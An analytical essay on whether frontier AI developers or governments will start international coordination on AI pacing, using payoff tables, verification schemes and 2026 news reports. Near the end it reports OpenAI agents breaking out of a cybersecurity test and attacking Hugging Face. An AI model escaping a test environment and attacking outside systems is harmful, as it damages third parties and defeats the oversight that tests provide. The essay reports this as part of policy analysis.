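# Who will start international coordination on AI: the developers or governments?

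## What it means to start international coordination on AI

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means that developers or governments in more than one country change what they do because the others do too. It can range from an agreed list of safety tests to a treaty with inspectors. Most current proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable at the time. These companies are few, most are in the United States and China, and their products easily affect people in other countries. Many writers on AI governance argue that these companies will not set up international arrangements on their own, so governments and the institutions they form must do it. Others argue that companies can begin the process, or that neither companies nor governments will act before a crisis.

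Who starts coordination matters mainly because AI is advancing faster than governments act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, complained that political institutions move very slowly, while AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published a call for oversight and a slower pace, and the head of OpenAI agreed within hours. Eleven weeks later, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Amodei puts the gap between US frontier companies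 at a few months at most, in remarks that appear in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, so the lead could change hands more than once before that summit.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) acknowledges that companies could slow down at any time, but lists several pressures against doing so, including competition at home and abroad, profit, and a White House that does not want to lose the US lead over China. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which all would gain from joint restraint but each gains by not restraining itself. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI therefore asked for common industry standards, so that a company that takes longer over testing does not fall behind a faster one.

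The difficulty of coordinating AI development depends partly on how many actors are involved. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists AI labs, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities, and concludes that no single actor can coordinate AI development alone. That list fits AI as a whole but overstates the number of actors at the frontier. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Four companies are few enough to negotiate, although endorsing a slower pace is much easier than keeping to one.

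Whoever moves first also shapes what comes later. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) points out that institutions are hard to change once they exist, so early decisions about them, including a decision not to create any, constrain later policy. *AGI and World Government*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers an extreme case in which a private company is first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. It predicts that the company's government would then step in anyway, hastily and without other countries.

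### Five jobs that "leading" runs together

The claim that governments must "lead" can mean at least five things: that they must propose an arrangement, bring the parties together, bind them, verify what they do, or enforce the terms.

Here, starting international coordination means making the first concrete proposal or commitment that developers or governments in other countries then join. Making a proposal requires no legal power. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable. If a Chinese developer adopted the same rule because Anthropic had, Anthropic would have started international coordination. If only OpenAI adopted it, the coordination would be useful but limited to the United States. Amodei's appeal to Congress on the same day was a proposal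 for domestic law, and it would start international coordination only if another country matched it.

Convening means bringing the parties into talks and keeping them there. Companies can do this among themselves, although rivals who want to agree on a slower pace may first need an antitrust exemption, which is legal permission to make an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid. Private bodies sometimes convene governments too. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) gives the example of the World Economic Forum, a body led by the private sector that runs pilot projects on AI policy with selected governments. But states chair the standing forums. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and can put AI at the top of the agenda, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promises. No company has an equivalent position.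 Governments can still attend a forum without agreeing to coordinate. The United States belongs to the G20, but President Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026 that it opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Companies and states differ most in their power to make commitments binding. A company can bind itself by a public promise, or a few partners by contract, but it cannot make law, sign a treaty or bind a rival that hasn't agreed. Erdélyi and Goldsmith use a scale from the political scientists Abbott and Snidal, who call law "hard" when it is precise, legally obligatory and subject to interpretation by a third party, and "soft" when it falls short on any of these. They add that soft law is the only kind non-state actors can use directly to order their dealings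 with each other. A state can legislate for every company on its territory, whether or not the company agrees. It can also join a treaty, which binds the states that have ratified it only from the date it enters into force.

Amodei himself concludes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." But the law he was asking Congress for could not ensure universal compliance, because it would apply to all American developers but not to Chinese developers in China.

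Verification means checking from outside that a party does what it promised. An AI company can agree to such checks, for instance by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) lists these assessors among the measures Amodei wants in federal law. Without a law, the company can withdraw the assessor's access, and it cannot send assessors into a competitor's offices. A state can give its inspectors a right of entry at home, but abroad it needs the other state's agreement, so states set up inspecting bodies by treaty.

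How closely to check compliance is a separate choice. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of methods, from least to most intrusive. The least intrusive is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. Next, an international body reviews whether each country has adopted and applied good rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Under the most intrusive method, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive methods.

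Enforcement means penalizing those who break the rules. A company can refuse to supply a customer or end a partnership, and the members of a private regime (rules and checks that companies in several countries set up and run themselves, without a treaty) can expel one another. None of this stops a determined rival from training its next model. A government can fine the rival or forbid the release, if its law allows. Against other states, governments mostly have to rely on withholding access. Ho and colleagues note that states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without aviation certification, and suggest that they could likewise refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, or make access to computing power depend on taking part. Only a few countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, could restrict computing power in this way, because they hold most of the supply chain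 for advanced chips.

One party doesn't have to do all five jobs. Only states can bind and compel, almost by definition, but that shows very little about whether companies will propose coordination. Much of the writing on this subject treats the first point as evidence that they won't.

### Who could act

The companies likely to move first are American. Axios' account of 30 November 2026, when several companies called for limits within hours of each other, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but no Chinese developer. An arrangement without Chinese developers would leave the American ones exposed to the competitors their government worries about most. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that November that a technological lead was the best defence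 against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Together, the American and Chinese governments could bind nearly all frontier developers, but it is unclear whether both want to. Chatham House, the London policy institute, sees little incentive for Washington to constrain an industry it hosts. Xi Jinping has called for coordination on safety, but the American president has so far rejected global rules.

Middle powers are states with economic and diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, such as Japan, India, Brazil or the members of the European Union. They can propose agreements and convene talks, and some can help verify compliance. Britain is a borderline case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The British government's AI Security Institute has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, which AP puts at roughly $10 million. Burnham has offered the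 institute's expertise to other countries, but he cannot order an American company to accept a test at its laboratories in California.

The United Nations has the widest membership and can speak for countries that no other forum includes, but it cannot compel either of the two leading powers. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that international organisations have many AI initiatives but no comprehensive framework, and that only a few states take part continuously in the most important initiatives.

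### The range of arrangements

What it takes to start international coordination on AI depends on the kind of coordination. Shared standards require the least. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith call them the first intergovernmental standard on AI. To start that work, someone had to propose the principles and convene the countries, but the other steps could come later.

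Incident reporting requires some trust, because a party that reports an incident admits its own failure. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. A channel lets either side report an accident but does not require it to.

A joint limit on pace is harder. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. Amodei has asked Congress to keep developers from using a new model to build the next one for 60 to 90 days. If Congress did so and China imposed the same wait in return, the two countries would have a joint limit. Each would want proof that the other was waiting, since a country that secretly broke the limit could gain a lead of months.

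An inspecting agency could supply such proof. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It is an intergovernmental institution, meaning a standing body created by agreement among states, and was founded in 1957. Ho and colleagues think that the heavy computing needs of advanced AI may make large projects easier to track, but they also note that negotiations over verification were fraught for the chemical weapons treaty and failed for the biological weapons treaty.

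In a joint research project, countries that might otherwise race each other would develop AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* defines such a project as one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee, and focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Such a coalition would coordinate its members, but they could still be racing against China.

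### Where the claim comes from

The early academic debate concerned the shape of an institution more than who would set it up. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) was about whether the world needed one central body or a looser set of arrangements. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had already proposed a central one in a preliminary version of their paper, which Stix dates to 2018. Their International Artificial Intelligence Organization would bring governments, industry and academics together under an intergovernmental body. It would start informally, issuing non-binding recommendations and standards, because states would not yet hand over authority in a field so uncertain and so close to national security. It might later become more formal, as the loose trade agreement of 1947 grew into the World Trade Organization. By 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith also accepted that an existing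 forum could take the role, such as the OECD's AI observatory or a group within UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency.

They argued that an intergovernmental body should be in charge because it would secure enough government involvement to change domestic policy and keep open the path to binding rules. They wrote that businesses are faster and more flexible than governments but do not necessarily have the public interest at heart. This is an argument about who *should* lead. They assumed that states would probably wish to cooperate, since none could escape the changes AI would bring, but they did not say which state would go first or what would prompt it to.

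Ho and colleagues divide international coordination on AI into eight tasks, in two groups. The first group, research and diffusion, covers conducting safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI and distributing access to it. The second, rulemaking and enforcement, covers setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. They assign these tasks to four possible institutions.

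| Institution | Main work | Precedent | Who would take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Expert consensus on risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Governments, with scientific experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards, help in applying them, perhaps monitoring | International Civil Aviation Organization | Governments, possibly with other parties |
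| Frontier AI Collaborative | Developing advanced AI and spreading access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Governments and companies in partnership |
| AI Safety Project | Large-scale technical safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Governments, AI companies and civil society |

States carry out most of the tasks in this scheme, above all where there are rules to monitor. For the Safety Project, however, Ho and colleagues expected the first push to come from "risk-conscious actors", including the US and UK governments, AI companies and civil society groups. The first two authors worked at Google DeepMind and another at OpenAI, so employees of AI developers were helping to design international institutions as early as 2023, though this did not commit either company to anything. The paper warns that international standard-setting tends to be slow. It suggests that smaller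 groups of frontier states might have to deal with urgent risks first, which would make other countries harder to enlist later.

Some writers instead favor private bodies over governments. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that a robust global regime is politically achievable and argues that private governance bodies work across borders more readily than governments do. That is a reason to think companies could start international coordination, but it doesn't show that they will.

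A campaigner's 2024 blog post, *why should leading ai labs join an open coalition of states*, states explicitly that developers will not bring about global governance themselves. According to the post, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't see this as their task, because private companies are not legitimate geopolitical actors and because they are constrained by the interests of their host country, which wants to keep its lead. This is weak evidence of what the companies think, since the post says that one of them "hinted" at the view and the others "implied" it, and its purpose is to recruit them to a coalition. A company that lacks standing cannot sign a treaty but can still make an offer to its rivals, whereas dependence on a government that wants to win could discourage even the offer.

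## The case that governments must lead

The argument that governments must lead begins with what happens to a company that holds back in a race. Its premises are as follows.

1. A developer that slows down on its own bears the cost itself, in lost time, lost customers and perhaps its place among the leaders.
2. Its rivals, above all those abroad, need not follow.
3. It cannot bind a rival, or inspect one that refuses.
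4. Investors and national policy both push towards speed.
5. So developers will not start international coordination, or whatever they start will not hold.

The conclusion that governments must lead combines two predictions that need different evidence. The first is that no developer will offer to restrain itself if doing so would disadvantage it enough. The second is that if developers cannot enforce each other's commitments, they may propose and even reach an agreement that later fails.

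### The pressures on a single company

Anthropic gave some idea of what a developer gives up by slowing down alone when, in November 2026, it delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers follow one another so closely, and said their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its sacrifice sound large, and one critic suspected that it had missed its schedule and called the slip restraint. Even so, a company that alone adopted the 60- to 90-day delay Amodei wants Congress to impose would be at a serious disadvantage, because it would go without each new model's help for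 that long.

Rivals kept releasing new models after Amodei called for a slower pace in his September essay. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the essay, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. This broke no promise, since Amodei had not asked for a halt, and Anthropic released new models itself that month. By Freedom Bunker's count, Chinese developers published new flagship models nearly every month of the year.

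The pressure from investors is harder to assess. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing a share offering and Elon Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion while Musk and Anthropic's CEO were both calling for a slower pace. Anthropic's prospectus described a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier. Yet Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* reports that the company's shares rose by about 9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading can't show how investors would treat a delay that lost the company its lead, and in the same announcement Anthropic asked Congress to put every American rival under similar limits. Still, the rise counts against the idea that investors punish all restraint.

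President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for milder rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on Amodei's proposals.

### Two developers and a penalty

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this collective-action problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the selfish choice is better for each side, whatever the other does.

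The numbers below are made up for illustration. Two developers, A and B, each decide once whether to slow down or continue, without knowing the other's choice. Higher numbers are better, and A's number comes first in each cell.

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 5 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by continuing. So A does better by continuing either way, and so does B, whose position is the same. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed. A mutual promise to slow doesn't help, because each would gain 2 by breaking it.

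Now suppose someone penalises any developer that continues. If B slows, A's reward for continuing is 5 minus the penalty, which is less than the 3 it would get by slowing if the penalty exceeds 2. If B continues, A's reward for continuing is 1 minus the penalty, which is then less than the 0 it would get by slowing. A penalty above 2 therefore makes slowing better whatever the rival does, so both slow and neither is penalised. A smaller penalty may not make both slow. At 1.5, A would still continue if it expected B to slow (3.5 against 3), but would slow if it expected B to continue (0 against −0.5), so one developer may well slow while the other takes advantage.

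The penalty also has to be higher if some violations go undetected. If inspectors catch half of all violations, it must exceed 4 to have the same average deterrent effect, and if they catch one in ten, it must exceed 20. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on verification, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable.

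A and B could write a penalty into a contract, but a contract binds only if a court will enforce it, and courts belong to states. Expulsion from an industry association deters cheating only if membership is worth more than 2. A dominant chip supplier could punish a cheater by refusing to sell to it, but the supplier would lose one of its best customers. Only a state can set a fine larger than what a company gains by cheating and collect it without the company's consent.

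A government has that power only within its own borders, however. Suppose that A is American and B is Chinese, and that only the United States imposes the penalty. A slows while B continues, so A gets 0 and B gets 5. Without the law, each would get 1. Congress would make its own developer worse off and the foreign rival better off, which is roughly what American opponents of regulation fear. If both countries impose the penalty, each developer gets 3. Each government therefore has good reason to legislate together with the other but little reason to do so alone, so when rival developers are in different countries, their governments need an agreement.

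LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues similarly, without the arithmetic, that any practical plan to slow AI progress must include a policy on China. One option is to throttle Chinese development through export controls on chips, tighter security at American laboratories and action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). In the example, throttling would protect A's lead, so A could slow without falling to 0. The other option is a deal. Amodei's version would ban dangerous uses such as designing biological weapons, require tests before release and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to automate AI development. He wants both throttling and a deal. Throttling needs no Chinese consent, but by itself it gives Chinese developers no reason to slow, and the lead it protects can still run out.

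### By what right companies would decide

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether companies should be the ones to decide, apart from what they are able to do. Writing five days after Amodei's September essay, Karpf accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation. In his view, Amodei's concern comes second to commercial ambition, since it did not lead Anthropic to delay going public. He also argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already runs the tests it wants the government to require of everyone, and that the company can revise the proposals if they get in its way.

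The principle is presumably that the pace of AI affects many people who don't work for these companies or own shares in them. Citizens can vote out a government but not a chief executive. If so, the objection doesn't depend on the payoffs in the example, and it would stand even if developers found a way to hold each other to an agreement.

Karpf also questions whether evaluators placed inside AI companies would be independent. Amodei cites bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's own employees, as a precedent. Karpf replies that the supervisors are there because the government requires it and backs them with large fines. If evaluators at an AI company earn a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earn, he argues, they will eventually apply for a job there, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people deeply invested in the company. He compares this to the relationship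 between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Some later evidence supports him. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting evaluators but says that neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators too. The real disagreement is over who writes the rules, and governments may have less say in that than their power to enact them suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American state bills with international approaches, finds that the strictest state bills failed while more modest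 ones, which mirror what the industry already does, became law. Elected legislators passed those laws, but much of the content came from company practice. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, makes a related complaint from the opposite political direction. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, he says that when rules target companies with armies of lawyers, those incumbents get to write the rules, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulator itself in check.

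A government's legitimacy is also limited to its own country. American voters can authorise Congress to slow American companies, but nobody in India or Brazil elected Congress. If the US government set the pace of AI development for the whole world, it would face some of the same objections as a company that did so.

### What developers concede

Developers accept much of this. In September Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. But he wrote that some forms of coordination among companies in democratic countries "will require government support", and he left coordination with authoritarian states to governments. By November he had concluded that universal compliance has to come from law. According to InfoCom, he welcomed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence but argued that a single company breaking its commitments is enough to endanger the public.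 He also wrote, as quoted by thezvi, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The AI company employees who signed a statement on pacing that summer likewise said that no company was in a position to slow down alone.

Anthropic had made a slightly different case a year earlier. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that the company supported California's AI safety law because it ensures that companies' commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly later". This is a reason for a company to want a law that binds it as well as its rivals, since its future managers may care less about transparency than its current ones.

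Such an admission is most convincing when the speaker stands to lose something by it, and a developer that asks for limits on everyone may lose little. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation whatever Amodei, its chief executive, writes, though he says he would love to be wrong. If Bullock is right, Amodei's words are poor evidence of what Anthropic will do, and the company's lobbying is further evidence that developers will not bind themselves.

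### Proposing without the power to enforce

Amodei believes that compliance needs a law, but he thinks companies should begin without one. Because laws take time while AI advances quickly, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime, he wrote in a passage of his September essay that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Business Standard reports that John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, also wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the American government gets involved.

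The payoff example gives no reason to think they are wrong, because it lets developers only slow down or continue, and leaves out the option of proposing a rule. A penalty that applied to both developers would raise each one's payoff from 1 to 3, so a purely selfish developer should ask for one. The premises about power concern only whether such a proposal would hold.

Some developers may not want to coordinate. A company that expects to win outright gains less from a rule that slows everyone, and it may distrust whoever would run the scheme. According to Freedom Bunker, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded to the September essay by telling companies to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel.

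Whether anyone abroad joins depends largely on how heavy a burden the restraint is. A shared safety test or a 14-day wait is a small burden for a developer, so a foreign rival risks little by joining and gains little by cheating. But when a limit could make a company lose its lead, a foreign rival has little reason to join if it expects others to cheat. The example may also be harsher than real life, because it assumes that the two developers choose only once and that each would rather win alone than slow down together. Those who think developers can start coordination dispute both assumptions.

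### When governments race too

The table may look much the same if A and B are the United States and China, except that no higher authority can impose the penalty. By Alberto's account, Trump answered the call for a slower pace by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. If both governments see AI as a contest, moving the decision from companies to states only replaces a race between companies with a race between states.

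There is also evidence that a government can be less willing than some of its companies. A newsletter article, *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, reports that Trump cancelled the signing of an order that would have created a voluntary safety framework, after Zuckerberg and Musk had each spoken with him. Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. OpenAI had supported the order. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House did issue with leading AI companies, was also voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation.

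People disagree about whether the American government already has the power to do more. The AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks the government could today, with almost no preparation, require American companies to slow down, but a reader replied that no law lets anyone do this. A new law would remove the doubt.

The best answer to the objection grants that governments may well fail to act, but holds that binding restraint still requires them because nobody else can impose the penalty in the example. Governments also have ways out of the race that companies lack. A legislature can pass a limit on the speed of AI development that takes effect only when the other country adopts its own, which removes the risk of slowing alone. States can also penalise each other by withholding chips or market access, but this changes behaviour only if it depends on what the other side does. In *We Must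 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls (Amodei, 2026). If the controls stay in place whatever China agrees to, they protect the American lead but give China no reward for slowing.

Governments may also come to value the outcomes differently. A company can lose no more than it is worth, but a government is responsible for damage to the whole country. If leaders concluded that an out-of-control AI system would harm the winner too, the payoff of 5 for continuing alone would fall. Once it was below the 3 for slowing together, each government would prefer to slow as long as the other did.

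Elections can also change a government's position, but they cannot change a company's competitive position. According to Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill on AI. Stanton also expects that such a bill could get a chilly response from the White House, which would have to negotiate any matching commitment from China.

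## The case that developers can start

Most people who think developers can start coordination accept that only a state can bind an unwilling rival. They argue that developers can go first because only a few companies matter, and those companies know the technology better than any ministry does and can change how they work in weeks. If the companies' scheme works, governments can then write a tested scheme into law.

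John Schulman of Thinking Machines took this view in July 2026. He was one of 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In a comment beside his signature, he wrote that he would "also like to see labs start designing these mechanisms voluntarily," even before the government gets involved. Since he also signed the request for government help, he presumably still wanted the government to join the work after companies started it.

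He also valued the statement for creating "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, which in game theory means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. A company that would slow down if its rivals did can't act on that willingness until it learns that they share it. Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the signatories came from every US frontier company and that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts supported the letter.

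The signatories agreed on little beyond the statement itself. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. The developers make a case for starting coordination but not for staying in charge of it. According to Fortune (2026), the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* likewise states that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules.

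### What companies can do before a law exists

A White House framework for testing new models illustrates how developers' expertise could help. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticised it in August 2026 for covering models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" without clearly defining them, and for exempting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The framework also encouraged companies to wait until just before public release to share a model with the government, and barred their employees from using the model after that. Schulman was among the critics of this last rule. Someone who had run a laboratory would probably have seen the problem sooner, though a developer helping to draft the rules would also have had its own interests to protect.

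Companies can also move quickly. Amodei promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, and less than five weeks later, on 15 October, the company announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to its systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry. This sequence is consistent with governments adopting what companies have tried, but it doesn't show that the accord's drafters took the idea from Anthropic.

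Some of this work already involves several companies. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared standard for grading the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. All four companies are American, and none of them falls behind its competitors by agreeing on a grading scale.

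### The race to the top

Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for the way good practice spreads without an agreement. One company shows that a responsible practice is possible, he says, and market pressures then push the others to copy it. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. Many candidates join Anthropic because of some practice it is known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

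This mechanism doesn't require a treaty or trust in a rival's promises. However, the evidence for it is mostly Amodei's recollection, and he refers to the practice only as "X". thezvi likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite X to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. The mechanism also seems likely to work best for practices that are visible and put a company at little disadvantage. A recruit may admire a company for publishing its risk reports but be less keen to join one that has fallen behind.

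OpenAI's response to the September essay is a better-documented example. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He added that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, so Anthropic's example may only have hastened a decision already close.

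Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. thezvi considers this nearly a fatal objection. If the "top" that Anthropic has reached is still far from safe enough, the practices it spreads may not make up for the acceleration it causes.

### When the choice repeats

In the previous section's example, two developers chose only once whether to slow down or continue. Each got 3 if both slowed and 1 if both continued, while a developer that continued alone got 5 and left its rival with 0. In reality, developers face this choice again with every model, so each can respond to what the other did last time.

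Suppose both slow until one of them cheats, and that the other then continues for good. The cheater gains 2 in the first round, because it gets 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Let *w* be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with this one. At 1 the two rounds matter equally, and at 0 the future doesn't matter at all. Slowing in every round is worth 3/(1 − *w*), and cheating is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Slowing is at least as good when

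*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A developer that values the next round at least half as much as this one therefore gains nothing by cheating first, even without a court or a fine. Restraint can last once both developers have begun it, but this doesn't give them a reason to begin, because a developer that expects its rival not to hold back still does better by not holding back.

The weight a developer gives the next round depends on its patience and on how likely that round is to happen. A race that one side could win for good makes the next round less likely. Suppose a developer would give a guaranteed next round a weight of 0.8, but sees a 40% chance that someone will gain an unbeatable lead before then. The weight falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just below the required 0.5. A permanent win is probably also worth more than 5. If it is worth 10, the required weight rises to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or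 about 0.78. A cheater may therefore win before anyone can retaliate, and recursive self-improvement makes this more plausible because it could quickly turn a short lead into a long one. Companies that hope to rely on repetition should start coordinating while nobody is close to winning outright.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a similar strategy among several teams. A "conditionally safe" team develops safely in the first round, and in later rounds only if every team in the group did so in the previous round. If one team cheats, all the conditionally safe teams stop developing safely.

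There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. An Unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but raised that player's chance of a setback at the end. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Participants were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had, and more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had played Safe. Those who started with Unsafe tended to keep playing it.

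This supports the idea that a first mover can influence how others behave, for better or worse. But players who fell behind tended to take more risks, which is a bad sign for a plan that needs Chinese developers to join while they are behind. The 338 participants were not running companies, and the effect of race position was statistically fragile. All of these patterns also came from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after the data failed to support their two main hypotheses.

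### When winning alone is dangerous

The case for developers is stronger if racing ahead alone is dangerous. Suppose a developer that races ahead risks losing control of its own system, so winning alone is worth only 2.

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A now does better by slowing too, because 3 is more than 2. Neither gains by breaking a joint slowdown, even in a single round, so the slowdown is stable. A joint race is also stable, because a side that slows alone still gets nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate but needs to be confident that the other will.

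How confident A must be that B will slow depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be the chance that B slows. A expects 3*p* from slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from continuing, so slowing is better when *p* is above 0.5. Developers in this position need good evidence about each other more than they need a regulator to punish them, and companies can supply some of that evidence.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) found that the same logic can apply to states. In its model, two states either pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning, they can enter a "Trust" world, in which each prefers a joint pause but fears the other will exploit it. A larger advantage for the winner makes a joint pause harder to sustain, and the pressure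 to race is greatest when the two are nearly level. American developers are roughly in that position, since they are only a few months apart. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Developers can try to change how rivals see the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own. If rivals took his advice, they might expect to gain less from winning alone. But The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the agents harmed third parties, not OpenAI's customers. A company that counts only its own losses could still put the prize at 5, even if the public would put it at 2 or less.

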